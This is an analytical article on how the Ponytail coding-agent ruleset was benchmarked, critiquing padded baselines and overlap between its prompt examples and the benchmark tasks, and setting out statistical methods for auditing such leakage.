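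Ponytail saves 92% of lines compared with the original baseline. But asking for a single answer removes 92 of the roughly 100 lines without giving any advice about how to design code. Compared with the fairer baseline of 16 lines, Ponytail saves 48%.

Eberhardt's best-known conclusion, which InfoQ repeated, is that seven words beat Ponytail on its own benchmark. The winning prompt also kept the 14-word instruction to provide just one example, so by his way of counting it had 21 words. He did not report a result for the seven words alone or how much the results varied between runs, and a difference of 1.35 lines on a handful of short tasks could easily be chance. His test does show that a short statement of the principle came close to the whole ruleset on tasks where the date and caching examples were irrelevant.

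Another fault in the benchmark caused the search-box task to fail repeatedly in every arm. The generated code needed a web page, as the request implied, but the test environment didn't supply one.

The release notes for Ponytail 4.0.0 include other early results. On six tasks, the agent wrote 3,629 lines without a skill, 1,440 with Caveman and 490 with Ponytail. Ponytail reduced the line count by 86%, but Caveman, a skill aimed at prose, also reduced it by 60%, which may be a sign that this baseline was padded too.

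The notes for Ponytail version 4.6.0 describe a failure on llama3.2, an open model with 3 billion parameters. One run with the skill came out 17% below the baseline, and the next came out 50% above it. The project explains that such a small model doesn't follow the instructions. According to the same notes, the 80% to 94% range still held for larger models.

### Twelve requests in a real codebase

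A critic then raised the padding problem in the project's issue tracker, and the project rebuilt its benchmark. The new benchmark runs Claude Code with Haiku 4.5, unattended, on a public starter project that has a Python server built on FastAPI and a React website. The agent receives each of twelve feature requests four times. The score is the number of lines in the resulting changes to the files, so alternatives and commentary in the reply no longer count.

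The release notes for Ponytail 4.8.0 list more safeguards, including a completeness judge and a task that reproduces the critic's example. The judge is there so that an arm can't win by leaving out part of a feature. The critic picked the example to expose a weakness, so it is less likely to favour the skill than tasks the project chose itself.

The June README of Ponytail gives these changes relative to the agent without a skill:

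| Arm | Lines of code | Tokens | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ponytail | −54% | −22% | −20% | −27% |
| "YAGNI + one-liners" prompt | −33% | −14% | −21% | −30% |
| Caveman | −20% | +7% | +3% | +2% |

In the README's own table, both Ponytail and the short prompt improve all four measures, so the README is wrong to call Ponytail the only arm that does. The short prompt saves slightly more money and time, while Ponytail leads clearly on lines of code and less clearly on tokens. Ponytail also passed all the safety checks, compared with 95% for the short prompt. According to the README, the savings in cost and time depend on the model. GPT-5.5 uses so many tokens reasoning about the ladder of questions that cost and time can increase instead.

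The project also corrected its earlier claim. The README now describes 80% to 94% as "the per-task ceiling, not the average". Eberhardt told InfoQ that he was happy with the response.

The README also shows that the benchmark included a date picker. It lists the largest reductions as 404 to 23 lines for a date picker and 287 to 23 for a colour picker, because the agent used the browser's own input instead of building a component. The date example appears in both the older and newer versions of the ruleset, so it was in the prompt whichever version the project tested. The date picker request amounts to a rewording of that example, and the prompt contains the core of the answer.

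The colour picker is harder to classify. The ruleset doesn't mention `<input type="color">`, so the agent has to know that it exists. But the ruleset's example for dates differs from it by only one word.

The rebuilt benchmark also had a bug that worked against Ponytail. The plugin uses a hook, a small program that Claude Code runs at the start of every session, to put the ruleset into the prompt. According to JetBrains' *Ponytail Skill for Claude Code*, the project discovered that this hook was running in every arm of its benchmark, including the baseline, so both sides of the comparison had the ruleset. This would hide a saving rather than inflate it, as a talkative baseline does. The project documented the bug itself and presumably fixed it before the published runs, since two arms with the same ruleset would be very unlikely to differ by 54%.

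### How much the date picker could add to the 54%

The README calls 54% "the mean across 12 feature tasks". If this is the plain average of twelve percentages, they add up to 12 × 54 = 648. The date picker's share of that is 94.3, because 404 lines became 23. Without it, the average is

(648 − 94.3) / 11 = 50.3%

Leaving out the colour picker too, with its 92.0%, gives

(648 − 94.3 − 92.0) / 10 = 46.2%

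The README's wording could also describe a comparison of average line counts, which is the same as comparing totals. The result would then depend on how many lines the agent wrote on all twelve tasks without the skill, because the two pickers account for 691 of those lines. The table shows the plain average and two totals invented for illustration.

| How the 54% was formed | Without the date picker | Without both pickers |
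|---|---|---|
| Plain average of twelve percentages | 50% | 46% |
| Totals, with 3,000 lines in the baseline | 48% | 42% |
| Totals, with 1,500 lines in the baseline | 39% | 20% |

According to the README, the figure "reaches 94%" on one kind of task and is near zero on another, which suggests that the project averaged percentages. But *A deep dive into Ponytail* reports that the two arms wrote nearly the same code on backend tasks when the existing implementation was already small. If five of the ten remaining tasks had saved nothing, the other five would have to average 92% to produce a plain mean of 54%. So either few tasks came out near zero, or the twelve included more tasks with savings as large as the pickers', or the 54% was calculated from totals. The project's results file of 18 June has per-task tables, which readers can use to calculate the exact figure.

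All these calculations overstate what the example contributed, because they remove the whole task. An agent whose ruleset lacked the words about dates would still have to check whether the platform has a feature that covers the request, and many models know about the browser's date field. The colour picker is the best evidence for this, because its answer wasn't in the ruleset and the code still fell by 92%. But it is only one task, and it is too close to the date example to show much about how the rule works on less similar tasks.

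The short prompt's results set another limit on how much of Ponytail's lead the two pickers can explain. That prompt named no HTML element and saved 33%, which is 21 points less than Ponytail. If the 54% is a plain average, the pickers contribute (94.3 + 92.0) / 12 = 15.5 points to it. Even if the short prompt saved nothing on the pickers, about five points of Ponytail's lead would have to come from the other ten tasks. With four runs per task, a five-point lead may be chance, but the short prompt probably did save something on the pickers, which would mean more of the lead comes from the other tasks.

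The choice of tasks affects the average independently of the overlap, since a date picker would raise it even if Gebert had illustrated his rule with something else. Removing the two pickers doesn't correct for this, because the project also chose the other ten tasks. Testing the ruleset on tasks that someone else chose for another purpose avoids the problem.

### JetBrains' test on tasks from elsewhere

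In July 2026, JetBrains did this with 80 tasks from SkillsBench, using Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5. The test was the third in a series on add-ons advertised as saving tokens. In the earlier tests, Caveman achieved a reduction of 8.5%, compared with the advertised 65%, and a tool called rtk increased the agent's costs by 7.6%, despite advertised savings of 60% to 90%.

JetBrains first tried the simplest way to install Ponytail, which is to copy the skill into a folder and let the model decide when to read it. The skill's description includes an instruction to use it for any coding task, but the model never did so in ten sessions. A test of this installation would therefore have compared two identical agents.

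For the main test, JetBrains therefore put the ruleset directly into the prompt. It generated the text with Ponytail's own hook program, so the model saw the skill's exact words, although they came after the task instead of before it. JetBrains then checked the record of every run and found that the ruleset had reached the model in all the runs that were supposed to have it and in none of the others. This check would have caught the bug in Ponytail's own benchmark.

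The 15% saving in code (15.4% before rounding) is the median over the tasks. The total fell by 14%, from 10,205 lines to 8,756. The p-value was 0.088, which means a ruleset with no effect would produce a difference at least this large in about 9% of such experiments. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so the result is suggestive but not established.

The evidence for the 10.3% cost saving is stronger, with a p-value of 0.004. But only 46 tasks became cheaper, while 34 became more expensive, and JetBrains' uncertainty range for the median just reaches zero. JetBrains considers it defensible to say "roughly 10% cheaper on this workload", but not to promise 10% in general.

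JetBrains found that Ponytail saves code only where there is room to over-build. It grouped the tasks by how much code the agent wrote without the skill. The saving reached 31% on the largest builds, while the typical task with very little code didn't change. But JetBrains chose the boundaries between the groups after seeing the data, and grouping tasks this way can itself create such a pattern. If the agent without the skill happens to write far too much code on a task, that task lands in the "large" group, and an ordinary result with the skill looks like a saving. JetBrains calls the pattern a strong hint and not a law.

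In the group with little code, the total rose from 104 lines to 910 with Ponytail. On seven tasks, the plain agent ran its code directly in the Python interpreter without saving it, and JetBrains' counter excluded such code as scratch work. The agent with Ponytail saved similar code in files, which the counter included. The reverse happened on four other tasks. Overall, this added less than 2% to Ponytail's count, so it hardly affects the 15.4%, but it makes the total for this group meaningless.

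One task, which the ruleset's examples don't cover, was to export a three-dimensional scene for use in another program. The plain agent took ten statements to rotate the scene and write the file, because it built a wrapper object, rotated that and named every intermediate step. The agent with Ponytail rotated the existing object and took five. Both exports passed. The ruleset doesn't mention three-dimensional scenes, but it does forbid abstractions that nobody asked for. A single pair of solutions can't prove that this rule caused the difference, since two runs of the same agent also differ.

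The agent didn't follow every part of the Ponytail ruleset. It was supposed to add a special comment wherever it deliberately took a shortcut with known limits, but that comment appeared once in 80 runs.

JetBrains' pilot shows how badly a small benchmark can mislead. On the first ten tasks, with one run each, Ponytail cut code by 3%, raised costs by 9.6% and lowered the average score from 0.51 to 0.31. On 80 tasks, it cut code by five times as much, costs fell, and there was no detectable difference in scores. Ponytail's benchmark ran each of its twelve tasks four times, which reduces the effect of chance on each task's result, but twelve tasks are still a small sample of what developers ask for.

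The 15% and 54% figures come from tests that used different models and counted lines differently, so 15% is not a corrected value of 54%. JetBrains counted everything the agent wrote, including lines it later replaced. One figure is a median, and the other is a mean raised by the two pickers. The most important difference is that SkillsBench consists of data work, analysis and repairs, with few of the website components on which Ponytail saves the most. JetBrains accepts that its test doesn't refute the 54% on Ponytail's own tasks. The 15% figure may well be too low for a developer who mostly builds web pages, but it is a much better guide than 54% for one who mostly analyses data.

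### The benchmark of October 2026

The project has since rewritten the skill. The README of Ponytail 5 reports 53% less code, 41% less time, 26% lower cost and 45% fewer tokens. These figures come from a benchmark dated 7 October 2026, which ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each task. The scoreboard file distributed with the skill (Ponytail, 2026) describes the 39 tasks as feature requests in a real FastAPI and React codebase, bug fixes, security and privacy cases, and small apps. Hidden checks test 18 of the tasks for correctness and safety.

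This benchmark is better than the one from June because it has three times as many tasks and uses a much stronger model. The agent also left a test for 98% of risky logic with the skill, compared with 68% without it, so it didn't write less code by skipping tests.

Some of the tasks may overlap with the ruleset's examples. In the README's showcase example, the agent was asked to add a date picker to the website and wrote 335 lines without the skill and 10 with it. This request isn't listed among the 39, but it has the same form as the feature requests and involves an input component that the codebase already contains. The six security tasks include caching. The version 4.8 text had examples for both date pickers and caching, so the overlap in October depends on whether the rewritten prompt kept them. For caching, the overlap might even do harm, because a one-line cache can return one user's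 data to another if the developer doesn't consider who is making the request. According to the README, all 30 runs on the security tasks passed.

Two of the subjects, rate limits and CSV files, had already appeared in the project's original five tasks. The README describes no separate set of tasks for tuning the new prompt. On the same 39 tasks, the older version 4.13 reduced the code to 52% of the baseline and Ponytail 5 reduced it to 47%. If the project used these tasks to choose between drafts, some of that five-point improvement may not carry over to new requests.

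The method of averaging gives a date picker more weight than it would have in a plain mean. The project takes the median of the runs on each task and then forms a geometric mean. If r is the share of the baseline's code that remains on a task, the geometric mean over n tasks is

G = (r₁ × r₂ × … × rₙ)^(1/n)

The geometric mean has an advantage for ratios, because halving the code on one task and doubling it on another cancel out. But values close to zero pull it down strongly. If 3% of the code remains on one task and 97% on another, the plain mean is 50%, a saving of 50%. The geometric mean is the square root of 0.03 × 0.97, or about 17%, a saving of 83%. A geometric mean is never larger than the plain mean of the same numbers, so it always gives an equal or greater saving. The 53% from October and the 54% from June would therefore not be directly comparable even if the model and tasks had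 stayed the same.

Suppose the date picker is one of the 39 tasks and its median result was 10 lines compared with 335. The share remaining is then 0.030. Taking it out of the product changes the overall share from 0.47 to

(0.47³⁹ / 0.030)^(1/38) ≈ 0.505

Removing this one extreme task from the 39 lowers the saving from 53% to about 49.5%. If the 53% were a plain mean, removing the task would lower it by only about one point.

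### The missing ablation

None of these tests had an arm that removed only the date example from the ruleset. Such a run may exist elsewhere, but Scott Logic and JetBrains don't report one, and there is none in the summaries of the project's own benchmarks. Eberhardt's short prompts and the "YAGNI + one-liners" arm come closest, but both replace the entire ruleset. When Ponytail does better than such a prompt, the cause could be the date example, the order of the questions, the instruction to look for platform features, or the longer and more insistent text.

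JetBrains' result makes it unlikely that the ruleset works only by getting the model to repeat its examples, because costs still fell on SkillsBench, where the date example could help little or not at all. We can't tell from this result how much the example contributed to the 94% saving on the date picker. It may have added almost nothing, if Haiku would have used the browser's date field after being told only to look for platform features, or it may account for most of the saving, if Haiku wouldn't have found that solution without the example.

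## Detecting overlap by comparing the prompt with the tasks

Anyone who has the ruleset and the benchmark's tasks can look for overlap without running an agent. The simplest check is to search for shared word sequences. A tester can also measure similarity in meaning, have a person or a model judge each pair of texts, or compare the ruleset with the tasks' solutions instead of the tasks' wording.

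Ponytail's rule about dates makes a good test case for all four checks. In the copy of the ruleset on mcpservers.org, it recommends `<input type="date">` "over a picker lib". Suppose a benchmark contains the ticket "let users choose a delivery day", and that the reference solution, the answer supplied with the task, is this line:

`<input type="date" name="delivery_day">`

The rule contains the core of this solution, so a good check should flag the ticket.

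### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a sequence of n consecutive words or tokens. To compare a task with a ruleset, the tester counts how many of the task's n-grams also occur in the ruleset:

overlap = Σ min(count of g in the task, count of g in the ruleset) / (number of n-grams in the task)

The sum runs over every distinct n-gram g in the task. Because it uses the smaller of the two counts, a phrase that appears ten times in the task and once in the ruleset counts only once. Liang and colleagues used this measure with n = 5 to compare model-written code with the human-written fixes in SWE-bench.

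A text of L words has L − n + 1 n-grams, so the six-word ticket has two 5-grams and no 8-grams. The only word it shares with the date rule is "a".

Developers mainly use n-grams to keep benchmark questions out of training data. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a current example. The developers split each benchmark item into a question, an answer and sometimes a passage of text. They searched every training document for any 8-gram from these parts and extended each match token by token. They checked their data against 208 benchmarks, and the highest match rate in any category was 0.026% of documents. According to the report, the search can't find paraphrased or translated items, so this figure covers only copies that are at least partly word for word.

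*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) shows how much such a search can miss. The researchers tested standard filters on pairs made up of a benchmark problem and a training text that poses the same problem, usually in different words. One filter combined a search for 13-grams with MinHash, a fast way to estimate what share of their word sequences two texts have in common. With the threshold for that share set at 80%, the filter removed at most 0.09% of the pairs. Earlier research on contamination usually looked for long exact matches. That test takes little compute and remains a first step, but newer work also searches by meaning.

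The 80% threshold would not work for comparing a whole ruleset with a ticket. If the ruleset has 1,000 words and the ticket has six, the two share less than 1% of their combined text even when the ruleset quotes the ticket in full. The tester should therefore split the ruleset into individual rules and examples before comparing them with the ticket.

### Similarity in meaning

An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of how close two embeddings a and b are is their cosine similarity:

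cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a · b is the sum of the products of corresponding numbers, and |a| and |b| are the lengths of the lists as vectors. The result is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and decreases as the angle between them grows.

No single similarity score separates a reworded task from one on a related topic, because typical scores differ between embedding models. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* therefore used similarity only to choose what to read. For each benchmark problem, the study took 100 training texts from the 0.1% with the highest cosine similarity and reviewed them for duplicates. All the training datasets it examined contained duplicates of problems from MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The paper describes its counts as lower bounds, since there are probably more duplicates outside the 100 texts.

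To apply this to the delivery ticket, the tester would embed the ticket and each rule, then rank the rules by their similarity to the ticket. The date rule should rank near the top because a delivery day is a date, but the rule is mostly a fragment of HTML, which some embedding models may place far from a sentence about deliveries. An example about choosing a delivery driver might well score higher, although its solution, a list of drivers from the database, wouldn't help with the ticket. Embeddings of the requests can also miss tasks that share a solution but not a subject, such as counting words and checking for anagrams.

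### Judging each pair

A person or a model can read one rule and one task together and decide whether the rule gives away the answer. A model's training data is too large to check this way, so the contamination researchers needed embeddings to narrow the search. With 15 examples in the ruleset and 39 tasks, there are only 585 pairs, few enough to judge every one.

It is better to ask the judge whether a developer who had read the rule would know how to do the task. For the date rule and the delivery ticket, the answer is yes. If the tester instead asks whether the two make the same request, the judge could reasonably answer no, because the rule doesn't make a request. The judge can also rate the degree of overlap, from the same wording to the same kind of situation, instead of answering yes or no. This method has no numerical threshold, so the tester should have two judges label the pairs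 independently and recheck the pairs they disagree on.

A judge needs to see the whole task, including any hidden checks. If the shop doesn't deliver on Sundays, the browser's date input isn't enough by itself, because a developer can set its earliest and latest dates but can't make it exclude one weekday. A judge who read only the ticket would then overestimate how much the rule helps. Judges can also miss an overlap if they don't know the solution. Someone who has never heard of the browser's date input may not see how the rule relates to deliveries.

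### Comparing the ruleset with the solution

The n-gram formula also works on code. The table shows its results for two requests and two lines of code, each compared with the date rule. Every word and symbol except quotation marks counts as one token.

| Text compared with the date rule | Single tokens shared | Sequences of 2 shared | Sequences of 5 shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| let users choose a delivery day | 1 of 6 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
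| add a date picker | 3 of 4 | 0 of 3 | too short |
| `<input type="date" name="delivery_day">` | 6 of 9 | 4 of 8 | 1 of 5 |
| `<input type="text" name="city">` | 5 of 9 | 3 of 8 | 0 of 5 |

Even "add a date picker", which names exactly what the rule is about, shares no two consecutive words with it. The solution to the delivery ticket shares a sequence of five tokens with the rule, because the rule contains the answer and browsers recognise their date input under only one name. A ticket describes what somebody needs, which people can phrase in many ways.

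The last line of the table is a text box for a city, which the date rule doesn't help build. It shares more than half its tokens with the rule because most form fields begin the same way. Only the five-token sequence distinguishes the date field from this one. The eight-token threshold from *K2-Horizon* would have missed the date field, since the code in the rule is only six tokens long. Short sequences would produce too many false matches in a large body of training data, but in a ruleset of a few pages the tester can read every match.

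A tester needs a baseline to decide whether a percentage is high. Liang and colleagues removed functions from code files and asked models to rewrite them without being given their names or specifications. Up to 35% of the 5-grams in the models' code matched the human-written fix on SWE-bench tasks, compared with at most 18% on other benchmarks. Some overlap is normal because programmers follow the same conventions, so the difference between the two figures is the evidence of memorisation. A tester could get a similar baseline for a ruleset by comparing it with the solutions to a benchmark that the ruleset's author can't have seen.

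A percentage can also hide a decisive match in a long solution. In the showcase example from Ponytail, the agent builds a date picker in 10 lines by combining the project's existing input component with the browser's date picker. Most of those lines are probably specific to the project, so only a small share would match the rule, even though the rule contains the main idea. Listing the matching fragments is therefore better than reporting only a percentage.

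Comparing solutions can also miss overlap. A rule that says "use the browser's own date field" in plain English shares no code with the solution. If the reference solution installs a date-picker library, the comparison will miss the overlap between the task and the shorter answer that the ruleset recommends. A colour picker built with `<input type="color">` would get the same scores as the city field, although a human judge would see that it is much closer to the date rule.

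### How SkillsBench screens its skills

SkillsBench applies checks of this kind before it accepts a task. Li and colleagues ban skills from containing task-specific answers or references to particular tests. An agent built with Anthropic's developer kit for Claude agents screens each submission for these and automatically rejects any task that fails. Other automated checks confirm that the reference solution passes the tests and that a person wrote the task description. A maintainer then spends at least 30 minutes on the submission. The maintainers also run agents with and without the skill, and consider whether the skill would help with similar tasks outside the benchmark.

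Only 87 of 400 submissions passed review. Li and colleagues don't say how many failed because of leakage. Toy data, unrealistic tasks and faulty tests were also grounds for rejection, so the acceptance rate doesn't show how well the leakage check works.

Li and colleagues describe one clear leak, from a separate experiment in which one agent studied a task and wrote a skill for it, and a fresh agent then tried to solve the task with that skill. For a task that involved repairing a web app, the first agent worked inside the environment used for scoring. Its skill named the faulty components and listed every label that the checker looked for. Claude Code passed with this skill and failed with the human-written one, which offered only general guidance and measuring tools. Across the whole experiment, agent-written skills lowered the pass rate by 8.1 to 11.5 points compared with no skills, so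 the leak was not visible in the average.

In the main experiment, human-written skills improved the results of all 18 combinations of model and harness, by 4.1 to 25.7 points. The average gain was 28.8 points on natural science tasks and 11.6 on software engineering. But the maintainers had rejected tasks on which the skill made no measurable difference, so the average gain probably overstates what a skill would add to a task chosen at random, though this selection makes sense for a benchmark that compares how well agents use skills. Even after this selection, skills lowered the pass rate on 13 of the 87 tasks.

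The ten tasks with the largest gains improved by 67 points on average. Li and colleagues examined them and found that several skills supplied a file format or a numerical property that the checker tests. They advise skill authors to concentrate on such details, which an agent can't work out by itself. That advice is in tension with the ban on task-specific answers, although the two are compatible when the detail is established practice in the field. For example, the skill for a flood-risk task names the statistical distribution that the US Geological Survey uses, which a hydrologist would be expected to know. The pass rate on that task rose from 1.9% to 68.5%. The earthquake task is also among the ten, but Zhang and Long found that its skill supplies a detail missing from the task description, so it is less clear that this skill teaches general expertise.

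*SkillsBench Review*, a critique of an earlier 84-task version, disputes the claim that contributors wrote their skills independently of the benchmark. The reviewers found that the task's author had added every skill file they examined. The skill for a task about hedge funds' official filings includes a script for comparing the second and third quarters of 2025, the same quarters the task covers. The reviewers accept that the script doesn't contain the answer, but the dates look like the task-specific values that the rules forbid. Even if a contributor first wrote the script for other work, the matching quarters suggest that somebody adapted it to the task.

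As a remedy, the reviewers propose that different people write the task and the skill. The skill's author would see only a general description of the task, such as "compare a fund's quarterly filings to find changes". They also criticise the choice of tasks. The largest gain in the version they reviewed, 51.9 points in healthcare, came from only two tasks. The benchmark also doesn't record how often professionals face any of its tasks.

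BenchFlow's *SkillsBench v1.1*, the description published with the dataset, calls the skills reusable and "not task-specific". Outsiders can check these points because each task's folder contains everything the four comparisons require: the task description, the skills, the reference solution and the checker.

### Finding out where an overlap came from

Once a tester has found a match, the version histories of the ruleset and the benchmark can help explain it. If the task is older than the rule, the rule's author may have tuned the rule to the task. If the rule is older, its author can't have copied it from the task, but whoever chose the tasks may have picked one that favours the rule. Ponytail's date example was probably in the ruleset before the project rebuilt its benchmark, so the choice of tasks is the more likely problem.

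Either problem is more likely when the same person wrote both texts. In *SkillBuffBench*, experts in materials science and biology contribute research tasks together with the skills they use for them. A skill the expert already used can't have been tuned to a later task, but the expert can still choose a task that suits it. Having separate authors is a safeguard only if the ruleset's author hasn't seen the tasks. Anyone can read a public benchmark, so the tester should compare its publication date with the date the rule was last changed.

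The history may also show whether failed tests influenced the prompt. A typical sign is a failed benchmark task, then a new rule that uses words from that task, then a better score. *SkillRevise* makes this easier to trace because it records the task-specific observations behind each draft.

Most rulesets have no such record. A version history leaves out unsaved drafts and private tests, so the tester also has to ask the author about these, and about whether an AI assistant with access to the tests helped write the rules. Logs of the benchmark runs can show what the agent was given, provided they include the full prompt. After several cases of cheating on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, its *leaderboard integrity update* required submissions to include a record of every passing run.

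### An audit procedure

Finding a task's solution in the ruleset shows that the agent could have copied it, not that copying produced the score. The agent might have used the browser's date input even without the ruleset, because it may have known about it from training. Similarly, when Cursor blocked access to known fixes, its agent's score fell much less than the amount of copying had suggested. Finding no overlap isn't conclusive either, since any check can miss some. The audit below therefore helps decide which tasks need a closer look.

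1. Take the ruleset from the logs of the runs, exactly as the model received it, and confirm that it was missing from the runs without it, as JetBrains did.
2. Split it into individual rules, examples and pieces of code.
3. For each task, collect the request, the hidden checks, the reference solution and the shortest correct solution you know of.
4. Search the requests and the solutions for sequences shared with the ruleset. Use short sequences for code, and read every match.
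5. Have two judges label every pair of rule and task by degree of overlap before they see any scores. Otherwise they may look harder for overlap on the tasks where the ruleset did well.
6. For each overlapping pair, note who wrote the rule and the task, which came first, and whether a failed test led to the rule.
7. Report the ruleset's effect separately for tasks with and without overlap, and rerun the overlapping tasks with the relevant example removed.

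## Detecting overlap by changing the prompt or the task

To find out whether a solution in the ruleset affected the score, the tester has to change the prompt or the task, rerun the agent and compare the scores.

Each experiment should change only one thing. In *I Put One Example in a Prompt*, rerunning the folder-browsing agent with the same tools but without the example address would have shown whether the example made the difference.

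### Five experiments

The table uses Ponytail's rule that the agent should prefer a platform feature that covers the request, with the browser's date field as the example.

| Change | Arms | If the agent repeats the example | If the agent applies the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the example and keep the rule | Full ruleset; ruleset without the date field | The saving shrinks on date tasks only | The saving stays about the same |
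| Replace the example | Ruleset with the date field; ruleset with an example about scheduled jobs | The saving shrinks on date tasks and grows on scheduling tasks | Both savings stay about the same |
| Use a short plain instruction | Full ruleset; "write the least code that works" | The full ruleset leads mainly on date tasks | Any lead extends to other tasks |
| Reword the task | Old and new wording, each with and without the ruleset | The saving may shrink with the new wording | The saving stays about the same |
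| Use tasks by someone who hasn't seen the prompt | With and without the ruleset | There is little saving | The saving is similar wherever there is as much room to over-build |

Deleting the example is the most direct test. The tester has to remove every copy of it from the text that reaches the model and change nothing else. If the saving on date tasks then shrinks, the agent may have lost the answer, or it may have lost an illustration of what "platform feature" means. In the second case, the saving should also shrink on tasks unrelated to dates, so the experiment needs both kinds of task.

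Replacing the example keeps an illustration in the prompt. The new example could recommend `cron`, the scheduler built into Unix-like systems, over a home-made timer loop. If the agent repeats examples from the prompt, the extra saving should move from date tasks to scheduling tasks. A shorter or vaguer prompt wouldn't cause that shift, so it would be stronger evidence of repetition than a drop in the saving after the example is deleted.

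A tester can use a short instruction, such as Scott Logic's "Follow YAGNI principles" prompt, to estimate how much an agent saves when the prompt contains no example. The tester should also include a sham instruction, which nobody expects to work, to see how much the results of two equivalent prompts can differ by chance.

Luu included a sham instruction, "Make no mistakes", in a blog experiment of September 2026 that asked Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol to implement the compression format Zstd. The experiment compared 26 prompt conditions, most of which named a testing method or tool, and four skills. The condition that added only the sham scored slightly higher than the one with no extra instructions, and most of the serious instructions scored lower than both. Someone who had tested only the sham might have recommended it, although Luu found no difference in how the agents worked.

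Rewording the task takes little effort. If the saving then falls, the agent was relying on the original wording, but even if it doesn't fall, the agent may still be repeating the answer.

Tasks written by an independent author test how the ruleset affects requests its own author didn't anticipate, which is what users care about most. The task author should know what kind of work to cover but not the ruleset's contents. JetBrains came close to this by using SkillsBench. The saving may also fall because the new tasks leave less room to over-build, so the tester should compare tasks on which the agent writes similar amounts of code without the ruleset.

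The 12-task comparison by kuldeepb19, in *Does writing less code cost you quality?*, found the largest reductions on user-interface and algorithm tasks. A date example is unlikely to help with an algorithm, so the algorithm result suggests a general effect. But people testing a skill have often read it first, and tasks written after reading it aren't independent of it.

### Separating the answer from the lesson

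A method from economics called difference-in-differences separates the two things an example can contribute. The tester measures how much the saving changes on overlapping tasks when the example is deleted, then subtracts the change on the other tasks. As before, E_o is the average saving on overlapping tasks and E_r the average on the rest. An asterisk marks the same saving after the deletion:

effect of the answer = (E_o − E_o\*) − (E_r − E_r\*)

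Here is an invented case:

| Tasks | Full ruleset | Example deleted | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlapping | 90% | 60% | 30 points |
| Other | 30% | 25% | 5 points |

Removing the example lowers the agent's result by 30 points on the overlapping tasks, from 90% to 60%, and by 5 points on the other tasks. The 5-point drop shows how much the example helped by illustrating the rule. The other 25 points lost on the overlapping tasks came from having the answer in the prompt. The agent still reaches 60% on these tasks without the example, so most of the 90% didn't depend on it.

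If 2 of the 12 tasks overlap, the benchmark's average with the full ruleset is (2/12) × 90% + (10/12) × 30% = 40%. The answer contributes 25 × 2/12, or about 4 points. The example therefore inflated the result on date tasks, as a critic might say, but hardly changed the average, as the ruleset's author might reply.

The calculation assumes that the example helps equally on both kinds of task. This may be false, because overlapping tasks often leave more room to over-build, so a vaguer rule hurts performance on them more. The other tasks should therefore resemble the overlapping ones in size and type but have different answers. For date pickers, suitable comparisons are a collapsible panel and a pop-up dialog, which browsers also provide. A colour picker is too similar to the example.

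The choice between comparing percentage points and ratios can also change the conclusion. Suppose the agent writes 100 lines on every task without the ruleset. Deleting the example from the ruleset raises the count from 10 to 15 lines on overlapping tasks and from 70 to 75 on the others. Savings fall by 5 percentage points in both groups, so the formula gives zero. But the code grows by half on the overlapping tasks and by only 7% on the others. The tester should choose the scale before seeing the results.

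When one example is replaced with another, each version of the ruleset contains one answer, and the difference-in-differences is the sum of the two examples' effects. If the date example raises scores on date tasks by 25 points and the `cron` example raises scores on scheduling tasks by 25, the difference-in-differences is 50 points. This larger difference is easier to detect with the same number of runs.

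### How many runs and tasks

Two sources of variation blur the result. Runs of the same task differ by chance, and the change in the prompt has a larger effect on some tasks than on others. Let σ_run be the standard deviation between runs of one task, and σ_task the standard deviation of the true effect between tasks. With n tasks and k runs per task in each arm, the standard error of the average effect is

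SE = √((σ_task² + 2σ_run² / k) / n)

More runs reduce only the part that contains σ_run, while more tasks reduce both. The next table assumes, for illustration, that both standard deviations are 20 points:

| Tasks | Runs per task and arm | Total runs | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 20 | 11.0 points |
| 10 | 5 | 100 | 7.5 points |
| 50 | 1 | 100 | 4.9 points |

Spreading 100 runs over fifty tasks gives a much more precise result than spreading them over ten. A tester with only one date task can repeat it many times to learn whether the example changes the code on that task. To draw conclusions about date requests in general, the tester has to write more of them, such as a form for a birthday, a report's due date or a hotel arrival.

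The formula relies on paired analysis, which uses only the task-by-task differences between the two arms.

A sign-flip test checks whether the differences could be due to chance. If the change in the prompt has no effect, each difference is as likely to be positive as negative. The tester therefore tries every possible combination of signs and counts how often the average is at least as far from zero as the observed one. With five tasks there are 2⁵ = 32 combinations. Even if all five differences have the same sign, two combinations are at least as extreme, the observed one and the one with every sign reversed, so the p-value can't fall below 2/32, or 6.25%. The test therefore needs at least six tasks to reach the usual 5% threshold, however large the effect.

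Detecting most effects takes many more tasks. A common rule is that an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times the standard error of its estimate. With the invented standard deviations and five runs per task in each arm, detecting the 25-point difference-in-differences takes about 15 overlapping and 15 non-overlapping tasks, or 300 runs. Detecting a 10-point difference takes about 88 of each.

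Deleting a ruleset's examples one at a time also risks false alarms. If 15 examples have no effect and each is tested at a 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or 54%. It is better to use the text comparison to pick one or two suspicious examples in advance, or to repeat any positive finding on new runs.

Luu's experiment shows that a large number of runs doesn't guarantee a meaningful score. Each condition had 160 runs, half of them at a higher effort setting. If about half the runs pass, the difference between two conditions still has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points.

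Agents given one skill, from the popular ECC collection, scored almost as well as agents given no instructions. But the seven agents that never opened the skill and the nine that opened it late passed every test, while those that read it early did worse. Agents opened another skill, from the security company Trail of Bits, in only 108 runs. Excluding the runs in which the agent ignored the skill could bias the results, because agents may be more likely to open a skill when they are struggling. Putting the text directly into the prompt, as JetBrains did, avoids this problem.

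Reading the runs can also rule out a false explanation of a good score. Luu's own short skill, which scored highest, included an instruction for agents to re-derive risky parts of the program in a fresh context. Agents almost never did this, so the instruction can't explain the score.

### A task on which the example is wrong

An agent that repeats the example and one that applies the rule behave the same way on an ordinary date task, but differently on a task that resembles the example and needs a different solution.

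Suppose the owner of a holiday cottage wants a booking form whose calendar shows nights booked by other guests as unavailable. The browser's date field can't do this. According to MDN's *&lt;input type="date"&gt; HTML attribute value*, a reference for web developers, the field accepts an earliest date, a latest date and a regular interval between selectable dates. A forum answer on CodeProject explains that a developer can't block specific dates and recommends a custom component.

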